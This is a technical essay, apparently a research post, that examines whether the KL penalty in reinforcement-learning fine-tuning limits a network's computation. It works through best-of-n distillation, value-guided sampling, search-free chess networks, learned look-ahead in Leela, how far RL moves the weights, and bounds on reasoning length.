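Ortega and colleagues could reply that these examples fall outside their theory, which assumes an unstructured set of options and a constant number of steps to evaluate the utility of each. Whoever writes the all-zeros program knows exactly where the target is. In the satisfiability example, evaluating a single option can take as long as solving the problem.

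This reply is correct, but it also means that the theory does not cover trained language models. They have learned many regularities from text, so they are hardly searching an unstructured set, and they answer without querying a reward.

Another reply is that the formula is an observer's description. Interrupted deliberation already fits this reading, since only an outside observer sees the agent as trading utility against cost. Gottwald and Braun take a similar position, writing that a cost that depends only on the initial and final distributions leaves out how the agent got from one to the other, and that the theory is in general not a mechanistic model of behavior. They compare it to thermodynamics and coding theory, which set limits on performance without specifying a machine that reaches them. This is more cautious than their earlier claim that any resource must increase with the amount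 of information processed.

The formula still holds in all three constructions as a description of behavior, because it no longer predicts how much computation a policy does. An observer could say that the policy that always answers "yes" and the policy that is always right both behave as if they had used 0.69 nats, but couldn't tell from this which one needs a bigger computer.

Gottwald and Braun suggest that the KL divergence can stand in for a resource, such as the time given to one procedure, when only that resource varies. When several vary, such as time, memory and power, a single number can't determine how to weigh them without further assumptions about the process.

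The divergence also predicts how much search remains when a trained network shortens a search without replacing it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues sample from a trained network until an output passes the test, and they prove that the logarithm of the expected number of draws is at most the KL divergence from the target to that network. If the reference model passes the test one time in a thousand and the trained network passes half the time, training cuts the expected search from 1,000 draws to two, but the target is still 6.91 nats from the reference model. Predicting the remaining search therefore requires the target's divergence from the trained network, whereas the training penalty measures divergence from the reference model.

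Gottwald and Braun connect the KL divergence to communication: the divergence is the amount of information needed to turn the prior into the final distribution. This fits the examples well. Sending the rewarded string to someone who doesn't know it takes 100 bits (69.3 nats), and sending the answer to a satisfiability question takes one bit (0.69 nats). Neither message gets longer if the sender took more time to find the answer.

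## Whether a distribution that is costly to sample becomes cheap once learned

If the KL divergence measured the computation needed to sample from a distribution by any method, a trained network would need as much computation for each answer as a search does. Best-of-n sampling is a good test case because its divergence from the reference model has a simple formula and developers have trained networks to imitate it with a single generation.

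### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model, scores them and keeps the best. Suppose that every answer has a different reward and that no single answer is at all likely. We can then describe an answer by its quantile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1, but the best of n draws has quantile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so it is usually close to 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

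KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 64 this is 4.1589 − 0.9844, or 3.17 nats, and the procedure takes 64 generations.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact for any model, is only an upper bound. It is exact in the limit where rewards vary continuously, and nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If no two answers have the same reward and no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 64 draws, the error stays below 0.01 nats if every answer has a probability under about one in a million, as most long texts do.

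Ties between answers can make the formula badly wrong. Beirami and colleagues give the example of choosing from several flips of a fair coin, with a reward for heads. As the number of flips increases, the formula grows without limit, but the actual KL divergence from a fair coin can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The table also includes the worked example from earlier sections, where all the wrong answers tie.

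| Reference model and reward | KL of best-of-64 from reference (nats) | Expected draws, most efficient rejection sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Many improbable answers, no ties | 3.17 | 64 |
| Fair coin, reward for heads | 0.69 | 2 |
| Right answer one time in a thousand | 0.20 | 62 |

Best-of-64 takes 64 generations in all three cases. For the coin, a rejection sampler needs far fewer on average because it stops at the first head. In the first row, best-of-64 is about 62 times as likely as a single draw to return an answer from the top thousandth of quantiles, and the ratio approaches 64 at the very top. So no method that samples this distribution by returning one of its own draws from the reference model can average fewer than 64 draws.

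### Learning the best-of-n distribution

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained language models to produce with one generation roughly what best-of-n produces with n. The name stands for best-of-n distillation, where distillation means training a network to imitate another model or a slower procedure. They start from the fact that best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of each answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹ when there are no ties. The best-of-n distribution is therefore a tilted optimum with log u as the reward and a penalty weight of 1/(n − 1), which is 1/63 for n = 64.

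Training repeats the following steps on many prompts:

1. Draw answers to a prompt from the reference model and score them with a reward model.
2. Generate an answer with the network in training, and estimate its quantile from the share of reference answers that score no higher.
3. Make the best of n reference answers more probable under the network. This reduces KL(best-of-n‖network), which is large when the network misses answers that best-of-n gives.
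4. Apply reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the estimated quantile as the reward and a KL penalty. This reduces KL(network‖best-of-n), which is large when the network gives answers that best-of-n avoids.

The third step takes n generations per prompt, which is too many when n is large, so Sessa and colleagues also train in rounds. The best of two samples from a best-of-two distribution is the best of four samples from the original, so six exact rounds of learning best-of-two would produce best-of-64. Each round moves the network 0.19 nats (log 2 − 1/2) from the previous round's distribution. The six steps add up to 1.16 nats, although the final distribution is 3.17 nats from the original. J-BOND, the practical version, generates three answers per training prompt, one from the network in training and two from a slowly updated copy of it.

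To see how well the network matched its target, Sessa and colleagues trained a summarization model with n = 8 and estimated both divergences during training, using 32 samples per prompt. Training on an equal mix of the two reduced both, whereas training on only one did less to reduce the other. They plot the divergences but don't report their final values, so the experiment shows that one generation can approximate best-of-8, but not how closely. Google also used J-BOND to produce its open models Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B.

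*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes running BOND in rounds as prohibitively compute-intensive, because every round needs several samples per prompt. Its own method needs less computation and treats training as a game between two policies, won by giving the better answer. The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 16 graphics processors and 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. It reached 77.2% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while a variant of J-BOND reached 76.1% in the first round and was no better after the third. These scores measure answer quality, and a network could do well on them without matching the best-of-n distribution.

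More recent results from robot control and simulated puzzles are mixed. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-n over candidate actions with a network trained to produce a high-scoring action in one step. It reports that the network reached 96% success on one manipulation task after a million training steps, while best-of-n reached that level in half as many. No setting of the network worked on a harder task, where best-of-n reached 91%. On a set of puzzles, the network peaked at about 30% and then got worse, while best-of-n rose to 40%.

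*FASTER* (2026) also reports that a network distilled from best-of-n did substantially worse than a method that filters candidates. It attributes the difference to the network's target shifting as the function that scores the actions changes during training. This problem is less serious for language models trained with a fixed reward model, as in the experiments of Sessa and colleagues.

A perfect copy of best-of-64 would still be 3.17 nats from the reference model, but it would need only one generation per answer. The 64 generations are therefore a requirement of searching with the reference model rather than a property of the distribution. Training also takes compute, which has its own lower bounds, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the training for each answer.

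### More divergence with fewer generations

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can also be compared by how much reward they gain for a given KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a separate "gold" reward model. Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains. It also took more KL divergence to reach the point where further optimization lowers the gold score.

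In this comparison, the trained policy is further from the reference model than best-of-n is, but it needs only one generation per answer, while best-of-n needs n. So the method with the larger divergence uses less computation at answer time.

Some of the extra divergence probably came from the training algorithm. A tilted optimum has the smallest divergence of any policy with the same average reward, so a training run that ends at any other policy has diverged more than its reward requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) indirectly supports this explanation. It replaces best-of-n with an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, calculated by reweighting samples from the reference model. With either method, the gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The support is indirect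 because this result concerns how reward grows with data, not reward per nat.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given divergence, it raised the score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score.

### Stored values for partial outputs

The experiments on distillation show that a network can sometimes replace a search. A theoretical paper from June 2026 helps explain what the network has to know in order to do so. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, study how many queries a program needs to draw one sample from a tilted distribution. They give each partial output a value, which in the notation used so far is

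V(partial output) = log E[ exp(r/β) ],

with the average taken over the ways the reference model might complete it. A partial output with many good completions has a high value.

These values turn the tilted distribution over whole outputs into a rule for one token at a time:

π*(token | text so far) = π_ref(token | text so far) · exp( V(text so far + token) − V(text so far) ).

A program that can look up V exactly never has to change an earlier token, and it makes a number of lookups proportional to the length of the output. Without guidance, sampling from a tilted distribution is typically intractable. Golowich and colleagues take both facts from earlier research.

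In the ten-token version of the worked example, the complete right answer has a probability of 1/1,024 under the reference model. With β = 0.1, exp(V) is 22.5 at the start, 44.0 after a right first token and 1 after a wrong one. The tilted probability of a right first token is 0.5 × 44.0/22.5, or 0.978. Later tokens are even closer to certain, and the probabilities of all ten multiply to 0.956, the same as when whole answers are tilted. A rejection sampler would generate about 979 complete answers to get one sample, while a program that has the values generates one. The tilted optimum is 6.44 nats from the reference model whichever method is used to sample it.

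A network that has learned the tilted distribution holds the information in V in its token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a token and the reference model's is the change in V when that token is added. Sampling from the trained network takes little computation because training has stored an assessment of where each partial answer is likely to lead.

Golowich and colleagues note that finding V exactly is typically intractable, and in practice developers train a second model to estimate it. They study estimates that are wrong by up to a constant factor. Small errors can build up over a long output, so the program may have to go back and revise. Known methods take roughly L² queries for an output of length L. Golowich and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, which answers a question Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010.

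A program can use fewer queries if it is given a list of F distributions that includes the target. It starts with the average of them all and eliminates at least half of those remaining whenever an estimated value shows that the average is badly wrong. This is an abstract model of test-time training, in which a network's parameters change while it works on a single problem. The algorithm has to go through all F distributions, so it isn't a practical way to save computation.

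| Information available to the sampler | Queries for one output of length L |
|---|---|
| Rewards of finished outputs only | Typically intractable |
| Exact values for partial outputs | Proportional to L |
| Values correct to within a constant factor | About L² in the worst case |
| The same approximate values, and a known set of F distributions | At most about L·√(log F) |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the size of the vocabulary. All four rows can describe the same tilted distribution, with the same KL divergence from the reference model. The rows differ in what information the sampler already has. This is a more serious problem than the distillation experiments for the view that the distribution itself determines how much computation sampling takes, because the difference in computation doesn't depend on an imperfect copy. But the counts treat each lookup as one step, however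 much computation it takes, so they don't show that a network of practical size can always supply the values.

### Chess without search

Chess gives a clearer measure of how much is lost when a network replaces a search, because the programs can play each other. However, the usual target in chess is the single best move, so there is no tilted distribution to match.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on evaluations from Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one processor about 24 years. The largest network had 270 million parameters and learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. To play, it evaluates every legal move, typically about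 30, and picks the one with the highest predicted evaluation, without searching any replies.

It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that the network has never seen. It was weaker against other programs, as the table shows. Ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other.

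| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would score about 9 points in 100 games against it, counting a draw as half a point. Some of that gap may come from the input, which contains only the current position and so doesn't show when a repetition is about to end the game in a draw. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a network with tree search, provides a more direct comparison. Search adds 566 points to its policy network's rating.

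Later work has cut the computation needed for strong play without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network whose internal structure follows the geometry of the board. The researchers trained it on games that Leela had played against itself, in which it searched 600 positions per move. The trained network has 191 million parameters and can choose a move in a single pass.

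It was rated 2374 in their tournament, compared with 2299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, and used 7.6 billion operations per move instead of 427 billion. A version that evaluates the position after each legal move reached 2466 with 152 billion operations. Both studies set the older network's rating at 2299, which puts the new versions about 340 and 245 points below the Stockfish teacher, but only roughly, because the tournaments had different players.

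Search remained useful with the better network. When Monroe and colleagues put the network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points, and versions of Leela with this kind of network beat Stockfish in several tournaments. For predicting human moves, however, a better network helped more than search. Their network with 79 million parameters predicted 57.1% of human moves without search, while an earlier one with 355 million parameters predicted 55.9% with search.

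A network trained on the results of a search can thus do without much of that search in new positions, though it plays measurably worse. Whether the network has learned to search internally is a separate question.

### When training pays and when search still wins

A network distilled from best-of-64 sampling saves 63 generations per answer. If training it takes as much computation as a million generations, the savings make up for the training after about 15,900 answers, ignoring the computation used for scoring.

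An example from image generation recovers its training time much sooner. *HyperAlign* (2026) describes a network that replaces a separate optimization for every prompt. Training took 8 hours of graphics-processor time, and training plus 1,000 prompts took 8.83 hours. Two methods that optimize during generation took 66 and 83 hours for the same prompts. From these figures, the network makes up its training time after about 123 prompts compared with the faster method and 97 compared with the slower one.

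Developers make a similar choice when they first train a language model on text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the amount that would make the best use of a fixed training budget. The extra training can be worthwhile if enough people use the model, because a small model needs less computation for each answer. The supply of useful text limits how much extra training developers can do.

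Delay can matter as much as total computation. A live voice system that uses best-of-n has to generate and compare all its candidates before it starts speaking. For this reason, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses search only to prepare training data. The method takes the model's lowest-scoring turns from real conversations, generates alternatives and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst.

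*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that search has the advantage when a few difficult questions matter more than a large volume of ordinary ones. There is no training computation to spread across thousands of later users, and the search can concentrate on the problem at hand. But search needs a good way to recognize a better answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which extra samples at answer time help more than extra training data if the reward model is accurate and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

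Many systems combine training with extra computation at inference. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports significant gains in playing strength when a language model guides a tree search. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats the training budget and the number of samples per question as a single decision.

Training can also prepare a model for search. A model trained to give its single best answer may produce candidates too similar for best-of-n sampling to help much. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) instead trained the small model Gemma 2B to do well when a program picks the best of its answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one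 correct answer among the 32 rose from 60% to 67%, so the model still often found correct answers that the selection step missed.

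## What does limit the computation of a trained network

A network's design determines how much it computes for each token. In a dense transformer, a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, most parameters account for one multiplication and one addition each time, so a model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, adds more operations as the text gets longer. In a model with 36 layers of width 4,096, attending to 1,000 earlier tokens adds about 0.6 billion operations, and attending to 27,000 adds about 16 billion, roughly as many as the 8 billion parameters require.

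The penalty weight β doesn't appear in this calculation, so the three Qwen3-8B models that Jia and colleagues trained at different ratios of reward to penalty weight all perform the same number of operations per token. β can still change the total number of operations for an answer if it changes how many tokens the model writes.

### Depth and serial steps

The number of layers sets a separate limit. Most operations within a layer run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. A network with 36 layers can therefore combine intermediate results in 36 successive rounds before it produces a token.

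A long calculation sometimes needs only a few rounds. Suppose a network reads a list of 1,000 boxes, each containing the name of the next box to open, and has to find where the chain ends. Opening the boxes one at a time takes 1,000 rounds. The network could instead work out, for all the boxes in parallel, which box is two steps ahead, then four, then eight, and finish in about ten rounds.

Other tasks probably have no such shortcut. One example is tracking the order of five cards through a long list of swaps. A simple loop can do this for a list of any length. Complexity theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what constant-depth circuits can. Under a standard conjecture, such circuits can't track the cards once the list is long enough. The result doesn't give a length at which any particular model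 fails.

In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) build such limits into the definition of a policy. They call a policy t-bounded if an idealized computer can choose its action within t(n) steps whenever the description of the situation is n bits long. They prove that if g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), some decision problem has an optimal policy that runs in time proportional to t(n), while every policy limited to g(n) steps gets arbitrarily less reward. For example, policies limited to n³ steps can outperform all policies limited to n² steps. A companion theorem on generalization shows that, on some problems, the best policy under the smaller limit matches the optimum on every training task but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones.

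The proofs use specially constructed problems, so they don't show how much extra time helps on an ordinary task. To test that, the researchers built a small network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which lets them add computation without adding parameters. Across 31 tasks, more repetitions generally improved performance, though on tasks with discrete actions it often peaked at five. On longer tasks than those in training, the network generalized better than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters. The designer chooses the number of repetitions, like the number of layers in a standard transformer.

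### Three ways to miss the tilted optimum

A network may fail to produce the tilted optimum because its fixed amount of computation is not enough, but it can also fail for other reasons. A small example separates three of them.

Suppose problems A and B are equally common, and the reference model solves each of them one time in a thousand. The reward for a right answer is 1 on A and 0.6 on B, the reward for a wrong answer is 0, and β is 0.1. The tilted optimum adds reward/β to the log-odds of a right answer, so it adds 10 on A and 6 on B. Now take a toy network that adds its only parameter, w, to the reference model's log-odds on both problems. Its design caps w at 9.

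| Policy | Added to log-odds, A | Added to log-odds, B | Average penalized reward | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 10 | 6 | 0.174 | – |
| Best separate w for each problem | 9 | 6 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Best shared w | 8 | 8 | 0.138 | 0.034 |
| Training stopped early | 7 | 7 | 0.126 | 0.012 |

The loss of 0.002 comes from limited capacity, because the network can't add 10 even when its parameter is set only for problem A. The loss of 0.034 is the amortization gap. The network has to use one value of w for both problems, and the best compromise is too high for B and too low for A. The last 0.012 comes from incomplete training, since a longer run would have reached 8.

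Capacity and amortization are related. A second parameter that let the network treat A and B differently would remove the amortization gap without raising the limit of 9. In practice the causes are hard to measure separately, because the gap between a trained network and a separate optimization for each input also includes any effect of incomplete training.

β sets the targets, so it affects the size of these losses. At β = 0.2 the targets are 5 and 3, and the limit of 9 no longer matters. But the limit comes from the network's design, the compromise from sharing a parameter, and the early stop from the training budget. The network also does the same work at every value of w, which is to add one number to the log-odds.

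Semi-amortized methods, in Amos's sense, can reduce the loss by refining the network's initial prediction for each input. *Iterative Amortized Inference* describes a recent version for models that adapt to a new task from its data. Most such models can process only a limited amount of task data at once, so the method refines a solution in steps, using a small batch of the data each time. It improved performance for several kinds of amortized model. Each refinement step adds back some of the computation that amortization saved.

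### Direct and amortized optimization

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge contrasts amortized optimization with direct optimization. Direct optimization is search at answer time, such as a chess engine's tree search.

Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers use extra computation differently. A direct optimizer can search more deeply and, with unlimited computation, would find the best answer. An amortized optimizer would instead converge on the best prediction of the answer given its training data, and that data may not contain a good answer. One commenter gave rejection sampling as an example of direct optimization and reinforcement learning against the same reward model as an example of amortized optimization. Both can be used to target the tilted optimum, so the distinction doesn't depend on β.

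The learned function might itself contain a search, because training selects for good answers and, on some problems, comparing alternatives internally may be the best way to produce them. Millidge considered this possible but expected powerful internal search to be difficult, because a forward pass has a fixed length and doesn't support the loops and branches of a tree search. Another commenter thought this too confident, since nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and the space of feed-forward networks is very large. Others replied that a policy can appear to pursue a goal when it only applies learned rules of thumb. Behavior alone can't show whether a network searches internally, so researchers have looked inside networks.

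### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-studied case is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters and chooses a move in one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the network represents later moves when it chooses the current one. It used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, and reported three kinds of evidence that the network does represent later moves. Here the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

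- **Activations.** Leela keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. The researchers replaced those for one square, in one layer, with values from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most sensitive of the squares with no special role gave an average reduction of 0.55.
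- **Attention.** One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Prediction.** A simple classifier trained on the internal values identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) extended their result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a classifier could recover the seventh only weakly. The network also considers more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one winning line, the network often chose the alternative. The importance of later moves varied greatly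 with the type of position.

A network may look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the chess network Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The evidence for look-ahead in these puzzles was similar to that in solved puzzles, although some effects were smaller. The later layers favored safer moves, and most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice. Adding a fixed vector that pushed the network away from safe play recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

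These errors also show how far a network can be from its training target. Leela's policy network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the abandoned puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The target was therefore correct, but such positions probably never appeared in training, and the network applied a preference that works in ordinary games.

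The measurements also illustrate the effect of depth. Choosing moves from the output of layer 10 gives a rating of about 1080, while the full network is rated 2268. A network trained to stop at layer 10 would presumably do better than 1080, because this one wasn't trained to produce its answer by that layer.

So a network that answers directly can contain some search, as the commenter on Conjecture's post suspected. But Leela's search has to fit into its 15 layers, and the network performs the same operations even in a position that needs no look-ahead. Leela's training target comes from tree search and includes no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so any limit on its look-ahead has another cause.

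### How far training moves the weights

The penalty might still limit computation indirectly. If it keeps the trained network's weights close to the reference model's, the network may be unable to learn a new, more demanding procedure.

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's parameters unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training and found that between 68.5% and 96% of parameters had not changed. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without a KL term, and 69.8% of parameters stayed the same with the term and 68.8% without it. They attribute the pattern mainly to training on outputs that the model already finds likely. In support of this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own accepted samples left 91.2% of parameters unchanged,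 while a preference-training method applied to unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged.

Much of the apparent stability of the weights comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits, so a small update can leave a weight unchanged. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) repeated their training in a more precise format and got the same performance, but every weight changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) used a count better suited to bfloat16 and found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues used the older count and only one model, but it is still evidence against a large effect of the KL term, since rounding applied to both runs.

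There is also a mathematical reason not to expect a close link between KL divergence and distance in weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that if one training step changes the policy by a small KL divergence K, the weights move by at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights. The bound needs μ to be positive in every direction in which the step can move. For K = 0.01, it is 0.14 when μ is 1 and 14 when μ is 0.0001. Weights that barely affect the output can therefore move a long way at almost no cost in KL divergence. K here measures the change from the previous step's policy, not from the reference model. The clipping of large updates in common algorithms also keeps K small for small steps, even when β is zero. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarizes this account by saying that the KL constraint limits the size of an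 update but not its location.

Training on a model's own outputs may keep the policy close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. For rewards of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unpenalized reinforcement learning ends at the always-right policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. But *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports that runs without a KL term deviated from that policy, in one direction in small transformers and in the opposite direction in language models. The penalty can therefore affect the final probabilities even if it barely affects how many weights change.

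Studies of the network's internal parts also find modest changes. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) identifies a circuit, a subset of attention heads that is enough to reproduce a model's behavior on a task. The circuit had 297 heads in the original model, about 296 after reinforcement learning and 265 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the original circuit's heads, so the circuit's membership changed more than its size. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise describes heads that become important during training and later lose that importance.

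Small changes to a network can have large effects on its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that training a small Qwen model on mathematics mostly strengthened a few features in its late layers, many of them related to formatting. When answers had to be both correct and in the required format, adding those features to the original model raised accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. In a related model, they looked at 29 problems that only the trained version solved when each version gave its most likely answer, and found that the original could solve all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training did improve reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

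These findings fit the idea that reinforcement learning often selects among procedures the network already has, but they don't show that the trained network computes less. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, a dense model is still dense after a sparse update. Even if a penalty were strong enough to stop all learning and leave the reference model's weights unchanged, an 8-billion-parameter model would still perform 16 billion operations per token. Keeping the weights close to the reference model's could restrict which procedures a network learns, but the architecture determines the number of operations.

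### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality, the standard of Russell and Subramanian, refers to computation directly. For a machine M, an environment E and a measure of utility, the bounded-optimal program is

p* = argmax V( f(p, M), E ),  over all programs p that M can run,

where f(p, M) is the behavior that results from running p on M, and V is its expected utility in E. Because slowness already lowers V, the definition needs no penalty for computation and no reference distribution.

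How close a trained network comes to bounded optimality depends on what counts as the machine. Suppose the machine is the architecture, and each setting of the parameters is a program. In the toy example, the highest average reward is 0.712, at w = 9. The penalized objective favors w = 8, where the average reward is 0.599, although both settings take the same amount of computation to run. If the reward is the true utility, the penalty moves the network away from bounded optimality in this example. If the reward is a flawed proxy for what people want, the penalized setting may be better, but for reasons unrelated to computation.

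Training can also fail to find a real network's best setting. With the vector that Sandmann and colleagues used to discourage safe play, Leela solved 92.4% of ordinary test puzzles, up from 88.6%, with almost no extra computation. On puzzles, at least, Leela's architecture can run a better program than the one training produced. The same change could make Leela weaker in normal games, which it was trained for.

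The gap is wider if "the machine" means the hardware, because the same chips can run other architectures. For instance, the newer chess network of Monroe and colleagues plays better than an earlier one while using less than a fiftieth of the operations per move. Designers can also add a term for computation to the training objective, for example by penalizing a network for each extra step it takes before answering.

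Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well on all sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine. A network that must answer in a single pass can fail even this standard. If the conjecture about constant-depth circuits holds, the network in the card-swapping task gives wrong answers on some long lists however fast its hardware is, while a short loop on the same machine gets them right.

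## Whether the penalty limits the length of written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and for these models the penalty has a real connection to computation. The reasoning is part of the output y, so a policy that fixes the probability of every output also fixes the probability of every length. The average number of tokens is

E[L] = Σ π(y) · L(y),

where L(y) is the number of tokens in y. At 16 billion operations per token, an 8-billion-parameter model performs about 1.6 trillion for a 100-token output and 160 trillion for a 10,000-token output, before counting attention. Written reasoning also allows more steps in sequence, because each token becomes input for the next pass through the network. A limit on KL(π‖π_ref) therefore constrains computation to the extent that it constrains length.

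### The KL budget in ARES

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, argue that a KL term is "a principled and operational thinking budget". They train models that work with text and images to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. They first fine-tune a model on examples whose length increases with difficulty. They then use reinforcement learning and control how much the model explores in two ways. A wrong answer loses reward if it contains too many high-uncertainty tokens on an easy problem, or too few on a hard one. They also add a KL term whose weight depends on the problem's difficulty and drops in passages where the model stays uncertain for several tokens.

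In the theory behind ARES, the policy must maximize average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model below a limit δ. The penalty weight β enforces this limit, and the solution is the tilted optimum. A controller raises β when the measured divergence is above its target and lowers it when the divergence is below. According to the RLHF Book lecture, the first paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models already used such a controller, so the new part of ARES is its interpretation of the target as a limit on thinking. The reward in this theory also subtracts a separate penalty for long or uncertain reasoning, so the KL term isn't the only restraint on length.

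### Two bounds on the average length

Chen and colleagues support their reading with two inequalities. For the first, suppose no output can exceed M tokens. The difference in average length between the policy and the reference model is at most M times the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2·KL), so

|E_π[L] − E_ref[L]| ≤ M · √(2·KL).

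Both averages lie between 0 and M, so they can't differ by more than M, and the bound adds no information once the KL divergence reaches 0.5 nats. Measuring length from the midpoint M/2 halves the bound, which raises this threshold to 2 nats. The bound is also weak for small divergences. ARES allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens in training, and at 0.01 nats the original bound allows the average to rise by about 2,260 tokens. The trained model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems averaged only 279 tokens.

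The second inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, follows from the optimum derived at the start. No policy's penalized reward can exceed β log Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Putting length in place of the reward and η in place of 1/β gives

E_π[L] ≤ (1/η) · log E_ref[exp(ηL)] + KL/η

for every positive η. The best choice of η gives the tightest bound, and a policy can reach it by tilting the reference model toward longer outputs.

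How much the penalty lets written reasoning grow depends on how often the reference model already writes at length. If the reference model's lengths follow an exponential distribution, multiplying the average length by m requires a KL divergence of at least m − 1 − log m nats. A different reference model might write 10,000 tokens in one response out of a thousand and 100 tokens in the rest, for an average of about 110.

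| KL from reference (nats) | Largest growth in average length, exponential | Largest growth, two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 times | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 3.1 times | 20.8 times |
| 6.9 | 10.2 times | 91 times |
| 10 | 13.6 times | 91 times |

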